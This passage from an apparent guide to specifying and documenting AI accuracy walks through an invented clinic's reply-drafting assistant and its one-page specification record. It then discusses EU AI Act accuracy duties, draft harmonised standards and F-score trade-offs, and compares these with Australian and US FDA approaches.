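The test was also too small to show that the rule meets its 10% limit on rejecting sound plug-ins. The rule rejected none of the 20 sound plug-ins, but the 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate extends to 16.1%. A team that wants a middle category should first run some old cases through the rule, count how many end up in that category, and check that someone has time to deal with them.

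### Revising the bar after deployment

Once the assistant is in use, the clinic can check the assumptions behind the bar. Lonkar suggests recording whether the reviewer corrected an error, missed one, changed something that was already right or passed an unclear case to someone else. The nurse can't record the errors she misses, so a doctor also rereads a random sample of the replies she sent, and the clinic follows up patients who went to hospital soon after a reply.

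Suppose these checks show that the nurse catches only 60% of critical errors, not 80%. To keep the critical error rate in sent replies at 0.1%, the clinic can allow only 0.25% in the drafts. B, with a bound of 0.3%, no longer passes, so the clinic has to restrict B or add another check until it has more evidence. The doctors should also make the bar stricter if an error they classed as minor turns out to send patients to hospital.

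Results in use can also justify giving the assistant more freedom. If B makes three critical errors in its first 10,000 drafts, the upper bound on its critical error rate is about 0.08%, which is within the limit. The 1,000 test messages were too few to show this. The bound is valid only if B hasn't changed in the meantime, the clinic chose the date of the count in advance, and the doctors are confident that they found nearly all the critical errors. The clinic could then let B send routine replies without review, starting with those about forms and opening hours.

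## Recording the specification and meeting legal requirements

The invented clinic has accepted system B on condition that a nurse reads every draft. An inspector, a new doctor or a patient's family may later ask why it did so, and by then the people who decided may have left. In the Brazilian project to classify citizens' proposals, researchers needed 43 artifacts and six interviews to work out what the team had wanted, even though one of the researchers had been on the team.

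### What the record has to contain

The record should let an outsider repeat the decision or dispute it. To repeat it, an outsider needs the exact materials, including the version of the system, the test messages, the drafts, the criteria and the instructions to the graders. The record should also give the reasons for the decision, because it is hard to dispute a weight of 100 for a critical error without knowing where that number came from.

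Here is a one-page record for the clinic, with invented details.

| Entry | Clinic assistant, specification version 2 |
|---|---|
| Intended use | System B drafts a reply to one patient message. A nurse reads and corrects every draft before she sends it |
| Criteria | Full list attached. Example: "Tells the patient to call an ambulance now, without conditions and before any other business"; skip if the message reports no current symptom on the emergency list |
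| Severity classes | Critical: could lead to death, permanent harm or emergency treatment in at least one in 100 patients who got such a reply. Major: wrong, late or needless care, with only temporary harm. Minor: right care, careless reply |
| Weights and source | Minor 1, major 5, critical 100. The doctors judged a missed emergency 20 times as bad as a needless ambulance, which is a major error |
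| Scoring rule | Count the worst error in each draft. Apply the limit on critical errors first, then compare the systems that meet it by total weight |
| Graders | Doctors grade every draft in which a critical error is possible, and a language model grades the rest. In a check on 500 drafts, the model caught 80% of faulty drafts and passed 97% of sound ones, but caught only one of five critical errors |
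| Test set | 1,000 messages that arrived after 20 April, one per patient |
| Acceptance bar | At most one critical error in 1,000 sent replies, with 95% confidence; share of acceptable drafts at most 5 points below the nurses' own replies |
| Results | B: 125 minor, 15 major and 0 critical errors. A: 80, 18 and 2. The nurse caught all 17 planted critical errors. On 500 of the messages, B was 1 point below the nurses (lower limit 3.7 points below) |
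| Date frozen | Version 1: 2 March. Version 2: 20 April |
| Changes | Version 2 adds sudden loss of vision to the emergency list. The doctors noticed the gap after the first final test, regraded both systems' drafts and tested again on new messages |
| Disagreements | One doctor preferred a critical weight of 25. B has the lower loss at either weight |
| Approval | Two doctors, the head nurse and the manager signed both versions and the decision of 1 June |

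The record includes the results for A even though the clinic rejected it. A reader who thinks a critical error should count only 10 can work out from the two sets of counts that A would then have the lower loss, at 190 against 200. She can also see that changing the weight would not have changed the decision, because A made two critical errors, too many for the clinic to accept it on the same terms as B.

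The dates let a reader check that the clinic set the bar before it had the result, but anyone can type an earlier date on a document. A version-control system that timestamps each change is better evidence, and a copy held by someone outside the clinic is better still. The clinic can't publish its patients' messages, so most outsiders can dispute the weights and the bar but not the individual verdicts. An inspector with access to the messages can regrade a sample.

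### What EU law requires

The law requires much of this record for some systems. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets accuracy requirements only for "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under existing EU safety law. A melanoma detector would probably qualify as a medical device of this kind. The clinic's assistant might too, depending on its intended use, so the first row of the record can determine which law applies.

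Three parts of the Act bear directly on the specification:

- **Article 9** requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand. The clinic's limit of one critical error in 1,000 replies is an example of such a threshold.
- **Article 15** requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the system must maintain throughout its life.
- **Annex IV** requires technical documentation that lists the metrics, justifies them for the particular system, and gives the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people.

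The clinic's one-page record would fall short of Annex IV, because it gives no separate results for groups such as children.

"Accuracy" here means a system's ability to do the job its developers designed it for, not the share of its predictions that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point to this definition in the European Commission's request for technical standards. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. The organisation that uses it must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's performance.

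The high-risk duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The general date had been 2 August 2026. The amendment also simplifies smaller companies' documentation duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

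### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that showing a system is "accurate enough" requires four choices, each involving a judgement about harm. They use melanoma detection as their example.

The choice of metric determines which patients' harm shows up in the result, because precision doesn't count missed melanomas and recall doesn't count healthy people sent for needless examinations.

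**Balancing them.** A developer can combine precision and recall in an F-score, with a number β that sets how much recall matters:

F = (1 + β²) × TP / [(1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP]

TP, FN and FP are the numbers of true positives, false negatives and false positives. The formula squares β, so setting β to 2 makes a missed melanoma count four times as much as a false alarm in the denominator, which could mislead someone who meant it to count twice as much. Finding another melanoma also changes the numerator, so it doesn't always offset exactly four extra false alarms. An auditor who sees only the final score would struggle to tell what the developer considered important. Reporting precision and recall separately makes the result clearer, but the developer still has to choose a minimum for each.

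The test set should resemble the people who will use the system. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the training and test sets. With several characteristics, matching every combination can require more data than they have, so they may match each characteristic separately. A test set of 1,000 people could then be half women and 10% black, like the population it represents, but contain no black women because all 100 black people in it are men. Developers could not use it to measure how well the system works for black women. A similar conflict arises when patients have several photographs each. Keeping all of a patient's photographs in the same set gives a better estimate of performance on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the sets by type of image or camera.

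The threshold for acceptable performance depends on the system's role, as in the earlier comparison between replacing a dermatologist and supplementing a general practitioner. It also depends on the other three choices. A minimum of 90% means something different for recall than for an F-score, and the developer must decide whether every group has to reach it and whether the whole confidence interval has to lie above it.

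The paper is an analysis and doesn't measure how developers make these choices. It recommends documenting the judgement about harm as well as the number, and explaining how the judgement led to the number. The clinic's record does this for its critical weight.

### A standard that is still missing

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Following these standards is voluntary. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, if a system follows a standard that the EU's Official Journal has cited, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, and must prove otherwise if they disagree.

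The draft standard prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", was supposed to cover accuracy. In February 2026 the working group was about to send it to the Commission before a public consultation, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. The plan has since changed, and by July a data sheet from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed prEN 18229-2 as a transparency standard. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, still has the old title but describes a document about transparency.

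The accuracy rules now belong to a separate project, prEN 18229-4, rather than to Part 2, where papers from early 2026 suggest looking for them. DIN gives the project's starting date as 4 August 2026 and lists no draft.

Providers would be unwise to wait for the new accuracy standard, which may not be ready in time. By October 2026, only one standard for the Act had been cited in the Official Journal, and it covers quality management. Its draft drew 1,288 comments and failed a vote that closed at the end of January, but the finished standard was cited on 14 October, less than nine months later. The accuracy project has just under 16 months between its start and the first deadline for high-risk systems. That could be enough, especially if the drafters can reuse the earlier text.

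Even a finished standard probably won't contain a pass mark. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to deal mostly with procedure, such as how to select and validate metrics and what to document. They reason that European standards bodies usually avoid hard moral questions, that high-risk uses vary widely, and that researchers don't agree on acceptable error rates. The published scope supports this prediction. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will offer "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" and is not specific to any sector. A standard that covers every sector is unlikely to set error limits for particular uses, such as how many melanomas a detector may miss.

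The Act also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote their paper, it was unclear whether anyone was developing them.

### Should the law set the bar?

The best argument for an open-ended rule is that a fixed number would be wrong for many of the systems it covered. Suppose the law required melanoma detectors to have a recall of at least 90%. A program that flagged every mole would pass. Adding a minimum for precision would exclude that program, but precision depends on how common melanoma is among the moles examined. A detector that finds 90% of melanomas and wrongly flags 10% of healthy moles has a precision of 50% if one mole in ten is a melanoma, and about 8% if one in 100 is. The law could therefore allow the detector in a specialist clinic but ban it in a general practice, where it might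 do more good.

The objection is that providers set their own thresholds. Article 9 prevents a provider from lowering the threshold after seeing the results, but not from choosing a low one at the start. In most cases providers also assess their own compliance. An outside auditor may have too little access to the system to challenge the threshold, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues worry that providers will resort to superficial evaluations. Napolitano (2026) makes a similar complaint about fairness in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, arguing that limited transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power. The process of writing the standards isn't very open either. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make it more transparent, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards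 for AI*.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that the rule has to be open-ended and think the difficulty lies in applying it. That seems right, but how serious the difficulty is depends on who checks the provider's reasons. A melanoma detector would probably face an outside assessor before it went on sale. When a provider assesses its own system, the first outsider to read its reasons may be a regulator investigating a complaint. If such providers had to publish their thresholds and the reasons for them, buyers could object sooner, without every system having to meet the same threshold.

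### Australia and the United States

The Australian government's technical standard for AI in its own agencies covers how to define success criteria in *Statement 12*. Agencies must identify, assess and select suitable metrics. The statement warns that a single metric can give false confidence, and its long list of possible metrics includes how often a person had to intervene and the well-being of the staff who operate the system. Agencies must also consider the harm from each kind of error, and document the trade-offs so that the people affected understand them. They should review the metrics as the system develops and verify that the metrics correctly reflect errors and successes, much as the clinic checked its model grader.

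*Statement 12* doesn't call for agencies to set a minimum result. The team in Brazil could have met much of it, even though they reported F1 scores for a classifier without agreeing on a minimum score. Article 9 of the EU Act is stricter because it requires thresholds as well as metrics.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews performance evidence for particular medical devices before they go on sale. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The trial's targets, set in advance, were sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. The program achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could have been below the target. Readers can raise this objection because the target and the interval are both public.

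Most AI-enabled devices have reached the US market by another route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device's performance then becomes the standard for the new one. This standard is easier to justify than a threshold the maker has picked, but small declines from one device to the next can add up. For this reason, the clinic compares every version with its nurses' replies.
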